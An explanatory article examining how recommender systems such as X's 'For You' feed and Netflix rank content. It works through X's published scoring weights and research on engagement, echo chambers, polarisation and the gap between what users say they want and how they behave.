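# Conflicting goals of users, companies and societies in recommender systems

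## What recommender systems do and whose goals they serve

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or news stories, for each user. Recommenders fill the Facebook feed, choose the next video on YouTube and suggest music on Spotify. Two people who open the same app at the same time see different things because the software uses what each of them has done there before. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), Stray, Halevy and colleagues trace modern systems back to the "collaborative filtering" of the 1990s, which finds patterns across users, such as "people who liked this also liked that". They distinguish recommendation from search because a recommender can work without a query. The definition in the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, is broader. It covers any wholly or partly automated system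 that a platform uses to suggest information or set its order, and the text from the Council of the EU expressly includes search results.

Content moderation means removing, demoting, labelling or restricting content under a platform's rules or the law. The Act also counts cutting off a post's advertising income and suspending the account behind it. Usually, moderation first removes forbidden items, and the recommender then chooses among the rest. Demotion involves both moderation and recommendation. The post stays online, but the recommender ranks it so low that few people see it, so a right to post does not guarantee an audience.

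### How attention becomes revenue

Most large social platforms charge their users nothing and sell advertisers the chance to reach them. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, earned nearly 98% of its revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026 ($63.06 billion of $64.60 billion), according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). An average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of its apps each day in September.

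Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price of an ad. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported showing 14% more ads than a year earlier at a 12% higher average price. Together these imply growth of about 28%, close to the actual 27% rise in advertising revenue. The feed affects the number of ads more directly than their price, because people who stay longer scroll past more ads. Meta lists its ability to retain users and "engagement levels" among its business risks.

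Engagement is recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. *@elonmusk and @twitter*, a 2022 policy brief from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes a feedback loop in which the more someone does on a platform, the better the software predicts what will hold their attention, and the longer they stay. The brief treats maximum engagement as the overall goal of social media recommenders. But Stray and colleagues, some of whom built such systems at Meta, Google and Spotify, write that most recommenders have some form of engagement at their core with many other signals added, and that an item's score is typically a weighted mix of predicted reactions and those signals.

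Engineers cannot directly observe whether a post was worth someone's time, so they use engagement, which is plentiful, as a proxy, or measurable stand-in. Proxies can mislead. For example, if older people read more slowly than younger ones, a system that treats reading time as a measure of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied older people are. Proxies also tend to become less accurate once they are used as targets, as test scores do when teachers teach to the test. This effect is known as Goodhart's law.

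Besides tracking clicks, some platforms survey their users. Facebook, for example, has asked whether particular posts were worth users' time. Economists would call clicks revealed preferences (what people's behaviour suggests they want) and survey answers stated preferences (what people say they want). Only a tiny share of users ever sees a survey, so nearly all the data comes from behaviour.

Engagement and profit are closely related but not the same. Stray and colleagues point out that many services choose content with one recommender and ads with another, each with its own objective. They also note that a subscription service earns nothing from an extra hour of viewing unless that hour helps keep the subscriber. Even an advertising business would be worse off if its feed held people's attention this month but drove them away next year.

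### What each party wants

Users want enjoyment, information and wellbeing, and these goals can conflict within one person. An entertaining feed may satisfy someone tonight, while a more informative one would do them more good over a year. Stray and colleagues raise a harder case, in which a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder and research indicates that dieting videos harm such people. The platform must then decide whether to withhold videos the user is asking for. Users also want control over what they see, though a platform can satisfy them with little effort, since controls that do nothing may still make people more content.

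A company wants to retain its users, raise its revenue and keep its legal risk low. These goals conflict with one another as well as with everybody else's. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Associated Press). A related charge of $9.89 billion cut its operating profit for the quarter to $12.99 billion, although revenue grew by 26%. Meta also agreed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts, so lowering its legal risk means turning some users away.

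Content creators, such as musicians and video producers, also have an interest in what gets recommended. They need enough exposure to make a platform worth staying on, and a recommender that favours creators who are already popular may give the rest too little.

States want security, lawful speech and, often, political advantage. In its summary of the Digital Services Act, the European Parliament links the law's crisis mechanism to the manipulation of online information during Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia has restricted access to WhatsApp, and Meta (2026) blamed that restriction, along with internet disruptions in Iran, for a fall in its daily user count in the first quarter of 2026. Outsiders will often struggle to tell security from political advantage, because the power to demote foreign propaganda in a feed would work just as well on domestic criticism.

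The wider public, including people who have never opened an account, wants trust, fair elections and civil peace, but its interests are the least represented in the transaction between platform, user and advertiser. In economics, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside an exchange is called an externality. The Brookings brief applies this idea to news. Well-curated information benefits a whole society, but a media company can turn only a fraction of that benefit into advertising income, and it does not pay for the damage if its feed misinforms people. The brief also distinguishes whether a system does what its operator wants from whether the result is good for society, two questions that discussions of "misaligned" algorithms often confuse. Twitter's recommender in 2022 was doing well by the first standard, since it kept people on the platform.

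Misalignment is a gap between what a system optimises for and what a particular party wants from it, so the word means little unless the writer names the party. A feed can suit the company but not its users, or suit both and harm other people. Members of the public also differ in what they want. Free expression and safety are both public values, but a rule that lets anyone say anything will leave some people feeling threatened. Stray and colleagues do not expect every party to get exactly what it wants, but they think a system might still give each one something worthwhile.

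### Hou and Green's four levels

In *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, Hou and Green (2023) offer a way to order these parties. They define alignment as making AI systems compatible with human values, and they ask whose values are at stake at four levels: individual, organisational, national and global. The individual level includes families, and the organisational level includes churches, universities and local governments as well as companies. At the global level, the question is what kind of future humanity wants.

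Higher levels constrain lower ones: a national law limits what a company may do, and the company's rules then decide what a user may post or read. Lower levels also influence higher ones. Users complain or leave, companies respond, a powerful enough company sways national policy, and a group of nations can change international practice, as the EU did with its data protection law. Hou and Green use content moderation as their example. They argue that American law requires platforms to police little beyond copyright and crimes such as child abuse material, so a company can obey every rule and still do harm at home and abroad.

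The framework helps locate a conflict but is less useful for settling one, because it has no rule for deciding which level should give way. Agreement between two levels does not prove success either. Hou and Green concede that under an autocracy, systems that bring a population into line with its government would only strengthen the oppressor. The national level also does not separate a government from the public it governs, a distinction that matters for feeds. Hou and Green write that a country's moderation law typically expresses the values of its majority, though not always.

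Hou and Green also briefly set out the most familiar accusation against social media. In this account, a company that must maximise shareholder value ranks posts by engagement. Users get more of what they already like, so they stay longer and see more ads, which raises profit. They also stop seeing opinions that differ from their own. This produces echo chambers and then polarisation, which affects families, nations and global discourse. Hou and Green mention the attacks on minorities in Myanmar as a sign of the danger.

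They assert this chain without offering data, and they cite no study for the step from engagement ranking to echo chambers or from echo chambers to polarisation. The chain may still be true, but each link needs its own evidence. The link from engagement to profit is the best supported, as Meta's accounts suggest. Testing whether engagement ranking creates echo chambers requires comparing the feed people get with the feed they would otherwise have had. The direction of that effect is not obvious, because if anger at opponents draws replies, a system that rewards replies could show people more of the other side. Testing whether echo chambers cause polarisation requires researchers to change what people see and then measure how they feel about their opponents, as several experiments have done. The earlier links could hold even if a later one fails, so a company could profit from engagement ranking,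 and users could dislike the result, without the ranking having divided anyone.

### Echo chambers, filter bubbles and polarisation

An echo chamber, a term introduced by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is a setting in which people meet mostly views like their own, whether because of their own choices, their contacts or an algorithm. A filter bubble, a term coined by the activist Eli Pariser, is a narrowing of what a person sees that is caused by algorithmic personalisation. Someone who buys one partisan newspaper and has only like-minded friends may live in an echo chamber without going online. To show that someone is in a filter bubble, researchers have to show that algorithmic ranking narrowed what that person sees.

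The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a review of the social science, distinguishes echo chambers from filter bubbles and warns that data from one platform cannot establish that anyone is in an echo chamber, because a person who follows only partisans on Twitter may watch the BBC in the evening. The review found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 129 studies and found that results depended heavily on method. Studies of who connects with whom online often found echo chambers, while surveys and studies of everything people read or watch tended not to. Many researchers use the two terms interchangeably, and Hartmann and colleagues use "echo chamber" for both, so readers have to check what each study measured.

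Ideological polarisation is disagreement over policy, while affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side relative to one's own. Two people with nearly identical views on tax can still feel strong affective polarisation. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on which people rate a group. The score is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other party. The University of Arizona's *Affective Polarization* uses the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and reports that Americans' warmth towards their own party was 70.7 in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024. Warmth towards the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6, so the gap grew from 22.7 degrees to 49.5.

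Some of that fall may come from how the survey is done. People who fill in the form themselves rate the other party 6 to 8 points lower than people who talk to an interviewer, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). But face-to-face ratings alone also fell, from 48 to 26. The article cautions against reading a cold rating as hatred, and notes that people asked about a "party" may be thinking of its leaders rather than their neighbours.

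The United States is also an unusual place to study. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) reports that it has had the largest rise in affective polarisation of the past 40 years, while estimates of the level of polarisation are high in Türkiye, Hungary and Kenya and low in Japan and the Netherlands. People in all these countries use feeds that rank by engagement, so ranking alone cannot explain why polarisation differs between them.

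A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and researchers often compare other feeds with it. Algorithmic amplification is the extra exposure that ranking gives an item compared with a baseline, usually the chronological feed, and the term has no definite meaning unless that baseline is stated. Re-ranking changes the order of items that a platform's algorithm has already chosen. Bridging-based ranking favours items approved of by people who usually disagree with each other.

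### How to read the size of an effect

Experimenters mostly report their results in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average; if the answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the middle. The size of an effect is then

effect = (average of the treated group − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation.

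In a hypothetical case, people rate their warmth towards the opposing party at 20 degrees on average, with a standard deviation of 25. A changed feed raises the average to 22.5, an effect of 2.5 ÷ 25, or 0.1 standard deviations. This is enough to move a person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. American warmth towards the other party fell by 27.4 degrees over 46 years, or roughly 0.6 a year, so even this small effect would undo about four years of the decline if it lasted.

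Stray and colleagues cite a study that followed people over time and linked social media use with a fall of 5% to 8% of a standard deviation in self-reported mental health. On a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. It does not mean that 5% to 8% of users fell ill, or that anyone's mental health dropped by 5% to 8%. An average fall this small can come from a slight change in nearly everyone or a serious one in a few people, and the average alone does not show which. The figure also covers social media use as a whole, including friends and messages, and most studies of wellbeing have not separated the effect of recommenders from the rest.

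## How a feed is ranked

Each time someone opens a ranked feed, the software gathers candidate posts, filters out ineligible ones, predicts how that person would react to the rest, combines the predictions into a score for each post and makes some final adjustments. These steps are easiest to follow on X (formerly Twitter), which is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

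### What X has published

Twitter first released code in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. In a statement quoted in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm*, Twitter said it was withholding its training data and "model weights". Model weights are the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that a prediction model acquires in training. A feed also has scoring weights, a short list of numbers that set how much each predicted action counts towards a post's score. Staff can read scoring weights and change them by hand, and Twitter included a set of them in its 2023 documentation.

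On 20 January 2026 X published the code for a rebuilt system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Musk had promised a new version every four weeks. On 15 May X (2026) added a small pre-trained version of its prediction model and set out the scoring formula in the README, the file that explains the code. It left out the weights, so readers could see that X rewarded replies and penalised reports, but not by how much.

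X released the code for its ranking and filtering algorithm on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, reports that the new codebase includes the scoring weights and is 10 to 15 times the size of the old one. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, adds that X supplied its training code and made-up data for experiments. Real user data would tell outsiders more. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Outsiders can now read X's rules, but they can't reproduce a particular person's feed or confirm that X's servers run exactly this code.

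### Gathering and filtering candidates

X's default feed, called "For You", draws on two main sources. A system named Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. A model named Phoenix searches for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Phoenix does this search with a "two-tower" design. One half of the model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other half turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and a higher total means a closer match. If the first number stood for football and the second for cooking, a football fan at (0.9, 0.1) and a football post at (0.8, 0.2) would give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, while the same fan and a cooking post at (0.1, 0.9) would give 0.18. Real embeddings are much longer (256 numbers in the small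 model X released in May), and their entries rarely have such clear meanings.

This search eliminates far more posts than any later step, and a post it misses never gets a score. Phoenix cuts millions of possible posts to a small selection. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, finds that a few thousand candidates enter the pool, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen.

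Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user wrote or has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing words the user has muted. A second check, after ranking, removes deleted posts, spam and violent material. X selects 50 posts for 35 places because it expects this check to remove some. The second check is stricter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. JOPR counts 26 checks that X skips when the user follows the author, so a post can reach only the author's followers.

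### Predicting what the user will do

Phoenix also does the ranking. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. The model takes in the user's recent actions and the candidate posts, then estimates how likely the user is to respond to each post in various ways. X's May README lists 15 possible responses. The platform wants most of them, such as liking, replying, reposting or following the author. Four are signs of displeasure: choosing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. By August the model was making about sixty predictions per post, by JOPR's count, including how many seconds the user would spend looking at the post.

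Twitter's older system relied on hundreds of features that engineers designed by hand, according to Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. X says it has removed all of them and that the transformer now learns what is relevant from each user's behaviour. This makes the predictions harder to explain, since no engineer decided which qualities of a post should matter.

Transformers normally let every item in the input influence every other. X blocks this between candidate posts, so the predictions for a post depend on the user and that post but not on the other posts in the batch. This allows X to reuse scores. It stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so someone who refreshes the feed quickly may see mostly the same posts again.

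None of the 15 predictions in the README distinguishes a reply thanking the author from one insulting the author. Both count as replies, so if a user often argues with strangers, an accurate model will predict more replies from that user to posts that start arguments.

### Turning predictions into a score

X multiplies each probability by its scoring weight and adds the results:

score = sum of (weight × probability of the action).

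*X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) lists the August weights, and Antipov gives the same values for the main ones.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing by other means | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
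| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
| Viewing time, per second | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Many readers of the code divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a correction to the code explaining that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports it has already received. X also explained that the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like. On an average post, the report term therefore cancels less than 47% of the like term.

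The weights therefore reflect both how much X wants an action and how rare it is, and the published numbers do not separate the two. Copying a link may have a weight 40 times that of a like partly because few people do it. The penalties also do not follow severity, since a block counts for less than a mute. Viewing time, by contrast, has a weight that looks negligible, but ten predicted seconds add 0.04 to the score, as much as an 8% chance of a like.

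Twitter's 2023 ranking weights can favour a less popular post if it draws more replies. *Engagement Weight Calculator* gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so a reply counts 27 times as much. The blog of the software vendor OpenTweet lists the same two weights, along with 1 for a repost and −369 for a report. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* confirms the figure for reports.

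| Action | 2023 weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.05 | 0.675 |
| Score | | | 0.205 | | 0.700 |

The user is more than three times as likely to like Post A and twice as likely to repost it, but Post B ranks much higher because the user is more likely to reply to it.

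A small risk of a report would reverse the order. Post B leads by 0.495 points, and dividing that by the report weight of 369 gives about 0.0013, or roughly 1 in 745. If the model predicted a slightly higher chance than that of this user reporting Post B, and no chance of them reporting Post A, Post A would come first.

CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* quotes Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who read the original README as making a reply worth 27 reposts, twice the figure used here. Twitter updated its weights after the release, which may explain the difference. With a reply weight of 27, Post B would win by more, 1.375 to 0.34.

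### Adjustments after the sum

X then changes the scores by rules that its staff set by hand. JOPR describes five.

- If a post's predicted penalties outweigh its rewards, X compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
- X can lift one post by a little-known author towards the 15th or 16th place. The author must have fewer than 1,000 followers and the post fewer than 1,000 views.
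- Each further post by the same author counts for less. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, with a floor of 25%.
- Posts by strangers keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts by accounts the user follows.
- A final reshuffle gives up some of the total score for variety, by penalising posts that closely resemble others already chosen.

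When two people follow each other, X also raises the weight for replying to one another's original posts from 5 to 20. Suppose Post A's author and the reader follow each other, and Post B comes from a stranger. Using the August weights, Post A scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.27. Post B scores 0.275 before the discount for strangers and about 0.21 after it, so Post A now ranks higher. With the same predictions but without X's higher reply weight, Post A would have scored 0.12 and ranked below Post B.

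Advertisers' preferences can also change the order of a user's feed. After ranking, the software separates posts that are safe for brands from those that are not, and it may move ordinary posts so that ads appear only beside the safe ones.

### How companies choose the weights

A company can estimate from user behaviour how likely a reply is, but it has to decide for itself whether a reply should carry ten times the weight of a like. It usually does this with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the current weights and others to a proposed set. After some days or weeks, staff compare the groups on outcomes the company cares about, such as retention (the share of users who came back), time spent and advertising revenue. If the new weights do better, the company adopts them for everyone and tests another change.

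Large platforms can detect very small differences this way. Suppose 80% of users on the current weights return within a month, and 80.1% of those on the new weights do. With five million people in each group, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.025 percentage points, so a gap of 0.1 points is almost certainly real. With 50,000 people in each group, the typical gap from chance would be 0.25 points, which would hide the effect. A company with hundreds of millions of users can therefore raise retention through a long series of changes, none of which a user would notice on its own.

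X's code includes some of the tools for such tests. Antipov notes that some settings for promoting little-known authors depend on the user's experimental group. Another function consistently assigns each pair of post and viewer to one of 100 groups, so that X can withhold a fixed share of posts and measure the effect, though by default it withholds none.

The extra weight for friends' posts shows why a company might change a setting. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait", or posts designed to provoke anger. He said the company knew that angry replies were leading people to see more of it. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes him as saying that X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts the month before, and that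 ragebait had since fallen by an order of magnitude. The code adds 15 to the existing weight of 5, which makes it four times as large, not 15 times. X kept its reward for replies to strangers. Bier gave no data on the fall in ragebait, so its size is uncertain.

Facebook likewise changed its weights in 2018 to favour comments and conversations between friends. A company could also add a term for a user's predicted answer to a survey about a post, and test its weight in the same way.

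The company's goals enter the system through these choices. If X wanted its users to leave after five minutes, Phoenix would make the same predictions, but X would choose different weights and judge its tests by different results. Tests judged on retention and revenue also miss externalities. If new weights kept more users but made local politics more bitter, these tests would measure the gain but not the harm. Even a test that measured bitterness could underestimate the increase, because people in the two test groups talk to each other, and anger can spread from one group to the other and shrink the measured difference.

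## Where the ranking departs from what users want

A company that tests its feed on retention and viewing time learns what makes people stay. People can stay longer without getting more out of the feed, even when the company's only motive is to please them. The usual defence of this method, that nobody forces people to stay, therefore doesn't prove that they benefit from staying longer.

### The two-selves model

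Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl without thinking, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips or may be grateful to have the bowl taken away, but a host who judges only by how fast the chips go will refill it either way.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user automatically continues to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. They treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants.

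The model needs four numbers:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another. On average it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

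At first, the user gains *v* − *W* from each item. Once the reflective self has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these costs *W* and gives nothing back. Therefore:

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so the user wants five items. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

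| Moreishness (*p*) | Items wanted | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five sixths) | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Engagement doubles while the user's net benefit falls to zero. If *p* rises further, a visit leaves the user worse off. The reflective self foresees this and stops opening the app, so the number of items viewed drops from ten to zero. Staff who tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero net benefit.

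Better content also lengthens sessions. If *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to 8/9, the user again views nine items, but the net benefit is 9 instead of 1. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these two changes it has made.

What hooks people is often also what they enjoy. Suppose each item's value *v* rises with its moreishness *p*, so that *v* = 2 + *p*. The user's benefit then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as *p* approaches 0.55, and falls to zero at about 0.9. Engagement rises throughout, so a company could serve its users well for years by pursuing engagement, then push *p* past 0.55 without noticing that users are benefiting less.

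Even when no content is moreish, engagement can be a poor guide to what users want if some content takes longer to satisfy people and is worth less to them. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. They also show that engagement is a reasonable guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A platform could check by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If people are less satisfied after longer sessions, the platform is probably showing them moreish content that they don't value much.

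### What users thought of Twitter's choices

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. Each person judged both, so differences between people can't explain differences in how they rated the two sets.

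Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more under engagement ranking than in the chronological feed.

| What participants judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political opponent | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
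| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose. This supports engagement ranking and agrees with Twitter's own experiments, in which people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. But the political tweets the algorithm chose were angrier, and people wanted them less than those in the chronological feed. Readers' feelings about the other political side were recorded immediately after they read single tweets, and may have faded within the hour.

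Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet a score of 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant wanted less like it, and kept the top ten. The tweets in this stated-preference feed expressed less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in the engagement feed, and readers felt happier.

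It also had a political drawback, because people seem to choose to hear less from their opponents when they choose deliberately. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers did not feel significantly differently about either side than they did after the engagement feed.

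Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them, so polite tweets from the other political side may have been scarce. In a variation, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. Their participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats (56%, against 43% in a national survey).

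All this relies on people's answers, and economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more. Answers may not predict what people do, and respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Few people like to admit that they enjoy gossip or political abuse. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia tried to reduce this bias in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026). They interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers had them design a feed for a fictional person instead of improving their own. The participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-maximising feed would have, though they kept some posts for entertainment. The researchers excluded people whose behaviour matched what they said they wanted, so the interviews don't show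 how common the gap is.

Embarrassment could explain part of the result for political tweets in the Twitter audit, but it explains the stated-preference feed less well. Participants asked to hear less from the other side, which is the opposite of what people trying to impress a researcher would probably have requested.

### Replies and values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) traces one cause of such mismatches. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the researchers recruited 715 active American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard psychological questionnaire that measured 19 values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. A browser extension collected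 posts from their "For You" and "Following" feeds, the second of which shows posts from accounts they chose. The researchers then scored the posts for the same 19 values.

People mostly followed accounts that matched their values, but the posts X's algorithm amplified tended to clash with those values. In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers write that X was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. It was most likely to demote posts about looking after people, caring about those far away, being dependable and protecting nature.

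The researchers attribute much of the clash to replies. People engaged with many posts they agreed with, mostly by liking them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but they often went to posts that conflicted with the user's values, and the algorithm appeared to learn most from replies. That would be expected under the weights Twitter published in 2023, which counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. If every other interaction had been a like, replies would have supplied about two thirds of the total score.

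Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the researchers' own article confines this pattern to replies. If disagreement drives only replies, a company can fix the ranking by giving replies less weight, rather than having to stop ranking by engagement altogether.

Epstein and colleagues observed the feeds without changing them, so they did not test what a lower reply weight would do. Nikita Bier's account of how X's reply predictor spread ragebait supports their explanation. X has since changed its ranking, so the gap between its ranking and what users want may be smaller now than in 2024.

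The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more to the posts they replied to, which gave the algorithm a stronger signal to send more of them. Epstein told 404 Media that X may also carry more right-wing content. If the algorithm promoted posts about tradition and order to everyone, the mismatch would be larger for people who give those values a low priority, even if both parties replied in the same way. The ratio also doesn't give the size of either mismatch, so even the larger one may be small.

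Users may also want to see some posts that clash with their values. For example, someone who cares about protecting nature may want to know what supporters of a new oil pipeline are saying. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users re-rank their feeds by values they chose, but Epstein warns that feeds built only on people's values could become echo chambers.

### What personalisation does for Netflix viewers

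The best evidence for ranking by behaviour comes from Netflix, where people choose films rather than arguments. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) used five weeks of viewing data from about two million American subscribers in early 2025 to build a statistical model of what each person would watch. The model had separate terms for the person's tastes and for the effect of a recommendation. They then simulated replacing Netflix's recommender with a simpler one.

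| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Matrix factorisation, the kind of method Netflix used ten years earlier, infers tastes from patterns in who watched what. The concentration measure sums the squares of each title's share of viewing. For ten equally watched titles, it is 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. A rise of 42.5% would be like going from ten equally watched titles to seven. So Netflix's personalised recommendations lead people to watch more often and spread their viewing across more titles than a list of hits would.

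The researchers also asked why people who receive a recommendation are much more likely to watch the title than the average subscriber who doesn't. About 51% of the difference came from prior taste, since these people would have been more likely to watch it anyway. Another 7% was the effect the recommendation would have on anybody. The remaining 42% came from choosing people on whom the recommendation had an unusually large effect. Moderately popular titles gained most from this targeting, because people already know the biggest hits and the most obscure titles have too few potential fans to find.

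To check the model, Netflix ran an experiment with about a million users in each of eight groups, showing some types of title more often and others less often. The model's predictions of how people would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with what they did. The losses in the table are still simulated, because Netflix did not switch anyone to the older recommenders. Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses would be larger, since people would trust a worse recommender less.

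"Engagement" here means the probability that a subscriber watches something on a given day. It does not measure how many hours people watched, or whether they enjoyed what they watched or regretted watching it. In the two-selves model, a title someone loved and one they couldn't stop watching would both raise engagement. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the benefit to users, although they note that higher retention should reflect some benefit. All but one of them worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it.

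The study makes it hard to argue that personalisation only exploits people, since helping them find a good film among 7,000 is a real service. Its findings are hard to apply to social media, because a Netflix viewer can't reply to a film and subscribers pay the same fee however long they watch.

### Time people would rather not have spent

In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate how much phone use goes beyond what people would choose in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook ads. Participants installed an Android app that tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Allcott and colleagues call all of this social media, though browser time can include work or shopping.

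One randomly chosen group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group. Allcott and colleagues take this as a sign of habit, because the earlier cut made it easier to keep using the apps less.

Another group could set daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use this feature, but 89% did, and average app use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three more weeks, which people with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

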